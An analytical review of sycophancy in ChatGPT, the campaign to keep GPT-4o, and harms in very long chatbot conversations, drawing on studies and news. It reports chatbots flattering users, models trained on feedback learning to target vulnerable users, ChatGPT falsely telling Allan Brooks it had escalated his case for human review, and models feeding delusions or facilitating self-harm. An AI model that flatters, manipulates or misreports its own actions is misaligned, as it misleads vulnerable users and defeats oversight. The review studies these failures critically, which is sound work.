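OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, and a compliment that is pleasant the first time may be worthless by the twentieth, when the user realises that the model praises everything. Fortune quoted a similar comment, that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side" but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. On this view, heavy users should be better judges because they see enough answers to notice the repeated praise.

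The case is weak evidence for that view. HH did well on whether users came back daily, as well as on ratings of single answers. The people who complained that weekend had used it for about two days, but many had long experience of earlier versions. They could tell that ChatGPT had changed, which is different from growing tired of HH.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people do not come to dislike sycophantic chatbots with longer use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Throughout the trial, those with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better understood, and their sense of being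 understood grew. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Asking these people whether they liked the chatbot would not have revealed the harm, however long the company waited. Letting people compare styles does not solve the problem either. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Both studies concerned personal advice, and a programmer who needs to hear about a bug may tire of praise much sooner. Still, the results are evidence against relying on long-term satisfaction to solve the problem. On the same podcast, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called a user's return after three months a sign of value, but that measure has the same weakness.

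### The promised alpha phase

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would block releases over personality or reliability problems even when A/B tests looked good. Its main offer to users was an opt-in "alpha" phase, "in some cases", for those who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly run an opt-in alpha phase for ChatGPT's behaviour. Its *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 list several updates to tone and style but no such phase. The company may have run one privately, but without a public account, outsiders can't tell who took part or whether they changed anything.

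A few other trials looked similar. The closest was OpenRouter's *Polaris Alpha* (2025), an early snapshot of GPT-5.1 that the developer platform released on 6 November to gather feedback. OpenRouter did not name the maker at the time, so users could not knowingly compare the model with its predecessor. TestingCatalog reported in September 2025 that a menu of "alpha models" had appeared in ChatGPT, but the menu offered experimental agents and seems to have been released by mistake. In 2026 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners and organisations, but not in ChatGPT. An opt-in phase is feasible, since TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* describes an earlier one in which people clicked a banner to try the interface in other languages.

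OpenAI has been more open about collecting reactions after release. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, it kept the GPT-5 models available to paying users for three months so that they could compare the models and comment. It did much the same with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tested that model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and found 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims than with the previous model. It is sensible for users to point out failures and for the company to turn them into a repeatable test. This approach suits factual errors better than flattery, because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to flag it.

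### Who would volunteer

An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Early ChatGPT user using AI in real small businesses*, shows what one likely volunteer might be like. The writer uses the tools daily, offers to test new ones and complains that early users "feel forgotten". Such a person could report problems that staff never encounter, but may also hesitate to delay a launch because they badly want to be included.

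Other volunteers would join to campaign for a cause. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI held an open Q&A on Reddit about GPT-5.1, many participants used it to demand that GPT-4o stay available. In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of the most engaged users welcomed the behaviour that others would soon complain about.

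The result therefore depends on whom the company asks, and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of human ratings and found only a weak overall preference for validating answers. But where users had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points. On the same kind of claims, annotators recruited across five countries for a project on diverse values favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. The two groups saw different examples and had different instructions, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

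Even a random sample could miss the people most at risk. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If the same share of real users were vulnerable, a random panel of 50 would include none of them about 36 percent of the time. Any vulnerable users it did include would probably rate the model well, since the model would have learned to manipulate them to get good ratings.

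An alpha phase would be more useful if OpenAI invited a random sample alongside the volunteers and asked both groups for ratings and examples of specific failures, such as praise for a plainly bad plan. Staff could then check the examples against the Model Spec. But more testers would not have stopped HH, because in April 2025 OpenAI let good A/B results outweigh the objections of people who knew its models well.

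## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored it within days but removed it again in February 2026, and users were still campaigning eight months later. Many of them said they were losing a friend, which makes their evidence harder to weigh than the complaints of programmers who wanted Anthropic to repair a tool, Claude Code.

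### How OpenAI withdrew the model

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. At the launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints on Reddit from people who had lost a model their work relied on or suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models, and from people who had lost something closer to a companion. That Sunday, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their workflows, and said OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding how long to keep it.

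In late September, users noticed that another model seemed to be answering in their emotional conversations with GPT-4o. On 27 September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a chat turned to a sensitive subject, whatever model the user had selected. OpenAI had announced this plan on 2 September. Some users petitioned OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. Turley defended the switching as a safety measure, and it continued.

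OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. After the first removal, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months to move to another model.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate their chatbot that way. On 17 February, OpenAI also removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left was from November 2024, so people who turned to the API after the removal got an older model than the one they missed. API access to GPT-4o will also end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

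*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), traces how the campaign's demands shrank over time. Users first asked OpenAI to return the model, then to stop substituting others for it, then to release its weights (the trained numbers that would let anyone run it), and finally just to promise not to delete them. By October 2026, the main petition, which began in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures, and a petition to release the weights for research had 472. OpenAI had not responded to either of the last two demands.

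### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and applied whichever of ten labels fitted. Most posts got no label. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, 27 percent expressed attachment to it, and 6 percent expressed both.

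The 13 percent figure overstates how common the practical case was. Most of those 192 posts seem to have qualified through the label "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated and understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent of the total, mentioned productivity or automating tasks. The reported total of 402 posts for attachment may be too low, because Lai's codebook lists "reverse tool perception" (treating the model as more than a tool) under relationships, and that label alone applied to 489 posts.

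Lai also asked why private grief turned into a protest. A program searched the posts for words about losing a choice and words about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 28 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15 percent of the others. In the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the figure was 52 percent. The language of grief showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that OpenAI's removal of the choice helped turn individual losses into a collective demand. This is plausible, but the two categories partly overlap in meaning, because anyone who writes that OpenAI took away their choice is already close to making a claim about rights.

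Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify by theme. The two most common themes, at about 15 percent each, were OpenAI's handling of the dispute and people's experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2 percent of posts were mainly about alternatives.

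About 40 percent of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two reasons. Of these posts, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, 28 percent the lack of an equivalent, and 11 percent personalised help or a history of working together. Just under half of all the posts made a demand. Of those, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o, and 21 percent objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as the switching. These percentages are provisional. So far one human researcher has recoded 200 posts for reasons, with moderate to good agreement, and the same checks on themes and demands are still to come.

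The mix of reasons also differs by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and general criticism. Naito attributes the gap to a stronger emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture. The coding rules may also explain part of it, because they put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category and Naito found ambiguous tone more often in Japanese. But this affects only borderline posts, so it is unlikely to explain the full 40-point gap.

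### Who posts under a hashtag

Researchers can use a sample of #keep4o posts to establish that a grievance exists and to identify people's reasons and demands, but not to estimate how common the grievance is, because people who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

The posts are also an unreliable guide to the balance of opinion inside the campaign. Ten of the 381 accounts in Lai's sample wrote 416 posts, 28 percent of the total, so in principle they could have written all 402 posts that expressed attachment. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged about ten posts each. People also write for an audience, so the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that motivate them.

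None of the three studies measured how long or how often these people had used GPT-4o. Many of these people describe long relationships with it, and they were probably heavier users than average, but the evidence is about committed users, some of whom may not be heavy users.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) uses a broader sample of 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI systems, and compares the weeks before and after each major release. Around GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for years, but at the usual rate a rise that large would have taken about 89 weeks. Users complained about losing companions and about broken writing and coding workflows. The backlash therefore extended well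 beyond the hashtag, although Reddit users are keener on technology than most ChatGPT users.

### A test of lost empathy

Campaigners often said that GPT-4o was warm and its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to test this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist scripted the user's ten messages in each of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the user treats the chatbot as a companion. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of them, with standard deviations in brackets.

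| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 (0.73) | 8.80 (0.81) | 8.83 (0.63) |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 (2.26) | 8.93 (1.64) | 9.20 (1.03) |
| Advice safety | 9.70 (1.05) | 9.39 (1.51) | 9.28 (1.56) |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. When the user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Both comparisons rest on five conversations per model, and neither meets the researchers' significance threshold for comparing pairs of models.

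The result for empathy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Every model received the instruction "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which may have hidden a difference in how warm they are by default. The typical empathy score was 9 out of 10, so the scale had little room to separate good replies from memorable ones. The scripted users also couldn't react to the replies, whereas a real person may say less after a stiff answer or more after feeling understood.

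The AI judge is another weakness. The paper discloses that its first author founded the company that makes the judge, and nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human clinicians. AI judges can reward phrases that sound caring, even though a model can use such phrases and still seem cold to the reader.

The study also tested different models from the ones users had compared. ChatGPT users went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, in chats shaped by ChatGPT's own instructions and their accumulated history. The study used two small models through the API. Even its GPT-4o may have differed from the one people missed, since OpenAI never published a fixed version later than November 2024. The study casts doubt on the idea that newer OpenAI models in general can't respond to feelings, but it provides much less evidence about whether GPT-5 felt colder to someone who had talked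 to GPT-4o every night for a year.

### Whether users misnamed a real change

OpenAI's statements show that the campaigners had detected a real change, which the company made at least partly on purpose. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" relative to GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements, and it later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

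Whether they misnamed it depends on what they meant by empathy. Users who say "it lost its empathy" to mean "I no longer feel understood" are the best authority on that. But if they mean that the new model is worse at recognising what people feel, that is a diagnosis, and the little evidence there is points against it. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so a model that flatters less could seem less empathetic while reading emotions just as well.

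Keeman and Keeman have a different explanation. They think GPT-4o was more erratic, and that users remembered its occasional brilliant replies and forgot the rest. Their data only weakly support this. GPT-4o was much less consistent at detecting crises, but its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They reply that o4-mini was used mostly by developers, so few people would have seen its best replies. They also suggest that GPT-4o's refusals to give risky advice came across as care, but nobody has tested this.

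People with AI companions watch for such changes closely. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people in relationships with chatbots, describes members developing a vocabulary for the differences between versions. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found an immediate jump in discussion of model changes after GPT-5 arrived. This attention is useful to a company checking whether an update altered a model's tone. But in *My Boyfriend is AI*, 22 percent of the discussions about models reported that the personality had drifted within a supposedly stable version. Some of these users may have noticed an unannounced update, and others were probably imagining the change.

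Attentive users can also miss the most important faults. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis cannot judge whether the chatbot has recognised the crisis. If GPT-4o did miss early signs of self-harm, the switching that users protested in September was meant to address a weakness they were unlikely to notice. They correctly detected the switching, but ending it as they demanded would also have affected people in danger.

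A blind comparison would provide better evidence than either the hashtag or the AI judge. OpenAI could have asked committed GPT-4o users to talk to both models without labels, say which felt warmer and guess which was which. If they could tell the models apart, the company could have learned from their examples what it had changed. Otherwise, their sense of loss came mostly from knowing that GPT-4o was gone.

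### What 0.1 percent leaves out

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the real number may have been several times higher.

The percentage also appears to be a share of all daily users, including those who could not choose GPT-4o. Since August 2025 OpenAI had offered it only to paying users. If, for illustration, 5 percent of ChatGPT's daily users were paying, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option. If 10 percent were paying, it would be 1 percent. The 0.1 percent doesn't include free users who would have chosen GPT-4o or people who had cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

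Other features of the product pushed the number down. According to the February petition, ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so they had to switch back by hand. Someone who used GPT-4o twice a week for a particular kind of writing would not be counted on most days. It's unclear how OpenAI counted conversations in which the user picked GPT-4o but the system answered with another model.

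The campaigners were still a minority. Even on generous assumptions, a large majority of the people who could choose GPT-4o on a given day did not. Some may have kept the default, as people did with Claude Code's effort setting, but OpenAI's claim that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 is hard to dispute.

How much this matters depends on what the minority wanted. Making GPT-5 behave like GPT-4o would have affected hundreds of millions of people, and the views of 0.1 percent are poor evidence for such a change. Keeping GPT-4o as an option would have affected only the conversations of people who selected it. That decision requires weighing the benefit to the people who rely on the old model against any harm it does them and the cost of running and supervising it. OpenAI's percentage is relevant to the benefit and the cost, but it doesn't show whether those users were better or worse off for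 having the model.

### Working practice or attachment

On the more favourable reading, the campaigners were experienced users who knew what they were losing. They had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded, and their prompts and routines didn't transfer. Wu argues that a company knows how well a new model scores, while users know whether it can take over a particular job, and that a model that is better on average can still be worse for some of them. OpenAI partly accepted this when it said people had needed more time to move uses such as "creative ideation". Software companies routinely warn developers before removing a function and tell them what to use instead, so it was reasonable for the campaigners to ask for the same.

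On the less favourable reading, GPT-4o's own behaviour produced the campaign to keep it. People grew attached to a model that OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval and that tended to agree with them, and then cited how good it made them feel as a reason to keep it. Like the April A/B test, their loyalty is not an independent check on the model. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote "I hope it dies soon". The post was needlessly cruel to people who were grieving, but the worry behind it was serious, and by then several families had sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's conduct in long conversations. Naito adds that once attachment has spread, users will see even a change made for safety as the removal of a friend, so the company has a limited time in which it can act easily.

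The choice of version gives some support to the second reading. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o as it stood in March 2025. This appears to be the update that OpenAI restored after the April rollback, and which Altman had found too sycophantic. The coalition based its argument on OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence, the main objection to the model.

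Flattery can't explain all of the attachment, though. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, an Anthropic model that OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did not affect. Some surely came for fun, but one mourner credited Claude 3 Sonnet with shaping much of their life. People may become attached to any system with a recognisable style that they talk to every day.

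The two readings often describe the same person. One user in Lai's study called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and said that losing it without notice had hurt that business. In Wu's data, 63 percent of the posts that mentioned personalised help or shared work also mentioned trust or a relationship. Sorting the campaigners into professionals and lonely people would misclassify many of them, and users objected to being stigmatised in this way in about one in eight of the posts in Wu's data that made a demand.

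Still, attachment seems to have become more important as the campaign went on. People who mainly needed a working tool had reason to find a substitute and stop posting, but for others no substitute was possible. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it. Users could not take GPT-4o to another company, so those who wanted to keep it could only complain. Loud protest may therefore reflect how trapped people feel as much as how good the product is.

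Attachment makes users quick to notice a change in tone and willing to document it, but it also makes them likely to treat any change as damage and to ask for the old behaviour back, including the parts that harmed some of them. Their reports of change should therefore be taken seriously, while their demands should be checked against the views of people who aren't attached and against measures of harm. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. That distress is a good reason to withdraw a model slowly, whether or not it's a reason to keep it.

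### What the campaign changed

The campaign's clearest success was the return of GPT-4o in August 2025, which gave paying users six more months with it. OpenAI also began showing people which model had answered them.

The campaign probably influenced later models as well. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", through changes to personality, more help with creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said so in the post announcing GPT-4o's retirement, when it had good reason to show that it had listened. But the new settings do match the complaints. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found that sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less about GPT-5, not because they were enthusiastic about GPT-5.1.

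A warmth setting is a sensible answer to a vocal minority because it lets people who want a friendlier model have one without imposing it on everyone else. But it doesn't help people whose preferred setting is bad for them, since a user who asks for maximum warmth may be the one who most needs a model that disagrees.

The campaign had less effect on retirement policy. After the first backlash, OpenAI gave paying users of GPT-5 a three-month overlap with GPT-5.1, close to what the protesters had asked for, but GPT-4o's users got two weeks' notice. They had in effect been warned six months earlier that the model would be retired at some point, but had no date to plan around.

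Anthropic has gone further on preservation, promising in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. The promise covers storage, not access, though Anthropic did let paying users keep using Claude Opus 3 after retiring it in January 2026. There is no sign that #keep4o caused either decision, but the promise shows that a company can meet the campaign's smallest demand, not to delete the model, without running it for the public or releasing it to anyone else.

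Lai recommends planned endings, with archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Wu wants companies to gather users' experience before they make a major change. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-4o by inviting a random sample of the people who still selected it, along with some who had stopped, to try the tasks they cared about on the newer model. This would have identified work that the successor couldn't yet do and people who needed help with the transition. GPT-4o's most devoted users were badly placed to judge the separate question of whether it was safe to keep.

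## Harm that appears only in very long conversations

In May 2025 Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversation with ChatGPT and came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. The transcripts run to over a million words, more than any ordinary tester would produce. Brooks understood what had happened only at the end, and then tried hard to tell OpenAI. His case supports listening to people with extreme experience of a model, but it also shows how little they may notice at the time.

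### The Brooks transcripts

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

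Adler then ran some of the conversations through classifiers, programs that label messages by type, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering" agreement with Brooks. The result shows that OpenAI had tools that could have picked up the pattern. It doesn't show that the company ignored live warnings, because Adler ran the classifiers months afterwards and OpenAI had not committed to using them in its product.

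Using such tools on everyone would be harder. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a classifier caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. With 700 million weekly users, it would flag about 7.4 million people, of whom only about 6 percent would be true cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A long record of use could help, because hundreds of flags in one person's conversations over several weeks are much stronger evidence than a single flag.

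When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. He asked whether this was true, and it claimed that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had added a manual one. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

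Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After an automated screening message, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the facts it stored about him. He replied that this was not about personality settings and asked for someone in safety or legal to review it. The next reply was a generic explanation of why chatbots make false statements, with advice to press thumbs-down on bad answers. A third attempt, with files of excerpts attached, was no more successful.

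Brooks was reporting the combined effect of a month of answers, but a thumbs-down applies to only one. He had the kind of detailed, documented report that helped Anthropic fix Claude Code, but neither route he tried got it to anyone who could act on it. The false promises in the chat were arguably worse than having no reporting tool, because a less sceptical user would have believed them and not tried to report the problem elsewhere.

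### Why short tests miss the failure

Short test conversations provide no evidence about how a chatbot behaves at the 500th message of a long one, however many a company runs. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after weeks of agreement with a user it is responding to very different text from what a tester sends. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other over extended use. Their simulations show that this loop is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

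OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. A test that stopped after the first reply would count this conversation as a success.

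The most detailed evidence comes from people who gave researchers their chat histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 types of message, had a language model label the logs, and then checked 560 messages by hand. The model's labels agreed with the human majority 77.9 percent of the time.

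In these logs, the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

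This last result is a correlation. Romance may keep people talking, or people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to become romantic. The study also has no comparison group, and the team left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so it can describe harmful conversations but can't show which features set them apart from harmless ones.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used the logs of 18 affected users to build a test that developers can repeat on new models. They cut real conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages, gave a model the original exchange up to one of the user's messages, and had another model score its reply. They discarded each reply and returned to the original transcript for the next test. To measure the effect of length, they added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage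 self-harm 41.1 percent of the time when the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent.

Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which models discouraged harm by about 4 points, even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies in the transcript had shown the same behaviour. Copying those replies therefore does not fully explain the effect. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively facilitating harm.

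Because the researchers varied the length themselves, this is better evidence of cause than the patterns in the logs. It concerns only the model's behaviour, since no real person read the new replies. The comparison between lengths is also imperfect, because at each length the main analysis kept only the tests with enough earlier messages. The longest tests therefore came from conversations that were already long and may have been more troubled.

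Newer models did not always do better on this test. The older GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content in 32.3 percent of its replies, GPT-4o in 50.3 percent and GPT-5.4 in 15.6 percent. GPT-4o's rate was still far below the 86.2 percent in the users' original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers chose especially bad stretches of conversation. Some may be due to ChatGPT features that the test lacked, such as memory of other conversations. In that case, even a test built from real logs would understate the problem.

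OpenAI has since developed its own tests of long conversations, and in October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in difficult ones about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. It doesn't give the starting rate. Rises from 40 to 60 percent and from 60 to 90 percent are both 50 percent improvements, but the first would leave four times as many failures.

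The same post introduced "safety summaries", temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. They address a weakness of short tests, since two conversations can each look harmless until someone reads them together. For now the notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a man who thinks he has found a flaw in the internet would probably not trigger one.

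### What people notice from the inside

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, emails that Sam Altman received in March 2025 were one of the first signs that ChatGPT was destabilising some of its users. The senders said that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI therefore had early evidence of a fault from people who thought ChatGPT was doing something wonderful.

Some users do have doubts during these conversations. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who says that weeks of conversation with ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania and a suicide attempt. Lines told only ChatGPT that he feared he was delusional, and the logs show that it continued to feed the delusion.

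People without delusions also misjudge how they use chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. It focused on personal questions with no agreed answer, and on whether people asked the model to settle the question or to help them think. For example, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" is a request for a verdict, while asking how different people might see the boundary is a request for help thinking. The paper divided these requests into eight types, four of each kind.

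Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked how often they used AI in each of these ways. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Random guessing among eight types would have produced six or seven correct answers, so participants knew only a little about their own habits. They were especially likely to underestimate verdict-seeking uses. When one of these was among a person's three most common uses, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for other uses.

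In their written reactions, 35 participants expressed surprise, and 51 accepted the analysis as accurate. I would not rely much on the second number, because a language model had labelled the messages, and people who often let AI judge things for them may have believed its judgement of them too readily. The study also doesn't compare how well heavy and light users knew their own habits, so it can't show whether awareness gets worse with use. It concerns ordinary reliance, which is very different from what happened to Brooks.

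The share of messages that asked for a verdict rose steadily over the four years, which could reflect better models or changing habits. People who used AI for advice every day also asked for verdicts at higher rates, but the cause could run either way. There is firmer evidence about the model's role. In data from a longer study of sycophantic chatbots, covering 1,015 people, models that leaned towards one point of view led people to ask for more verdicts.

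OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already studied heavy use directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace OpenAI's first research on ChatGPT and well-being to the launch of a new voice mode in May 2024. In the resulting trial, published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so the findings about heavy use are correlations. Lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both.

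For a company choosing whom to consult, the overlap between heavy use, loneliness and dependence matters more than which causes which. A panel of its heaviest users would probably contain more lonely and dependent people than a random sample. The company could sensibly look for dependence among these users, but they would be poor judges of whether a model encourages it.

### Testers, donated logs and recovered users

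A company could recruit people like Brooks as testers before anything goes wrong, but they would be hard to find. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random panel of 1,000 has about a 50 percent chance of including none of them. The company could instead recruit people with a history of such episodes. That would mean exposing them to a model to see whether it made them ill, and stopping the test just as it began to produce useful evidence. Healthy testers would be safer, but they know it's a test and may never become absorbed the way Brooks did.

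Donated logs avoid this problem because the harm has already occurred. Donation is also practical on a fairly large scale. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, and donated 138,000 conversations. Researchers can also use logs to check what users remember. *RealCompanion* (2026), which draws on the chats of ten people with AI companions, found that the companion had started the exchange on 217 of 430 days, and says a survey would probably have missed this.

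People who donate their chats are unlikely to be typical. In the survey behind *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 167 of 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI agreed to share chats, and 37 of those sent only screenshots of fragments. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) warns that donors also choose which conversations to hand over, so the most shameful or frightening ones may be missing. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants came through a support group, and the rest had to be willing to describe themselves as harmed.

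It is hard to get consent from everyone whose private information appears in a chat log. One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have shared the log. A million words of private conversation will also mention relatives and colleagues who were never asked. Researchers can reduce what they expose. Cheng and colleagues kept only the labels for their analysis, not the messages, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes running models on local machines and paraphrasing quotations so that nobody could search for them.

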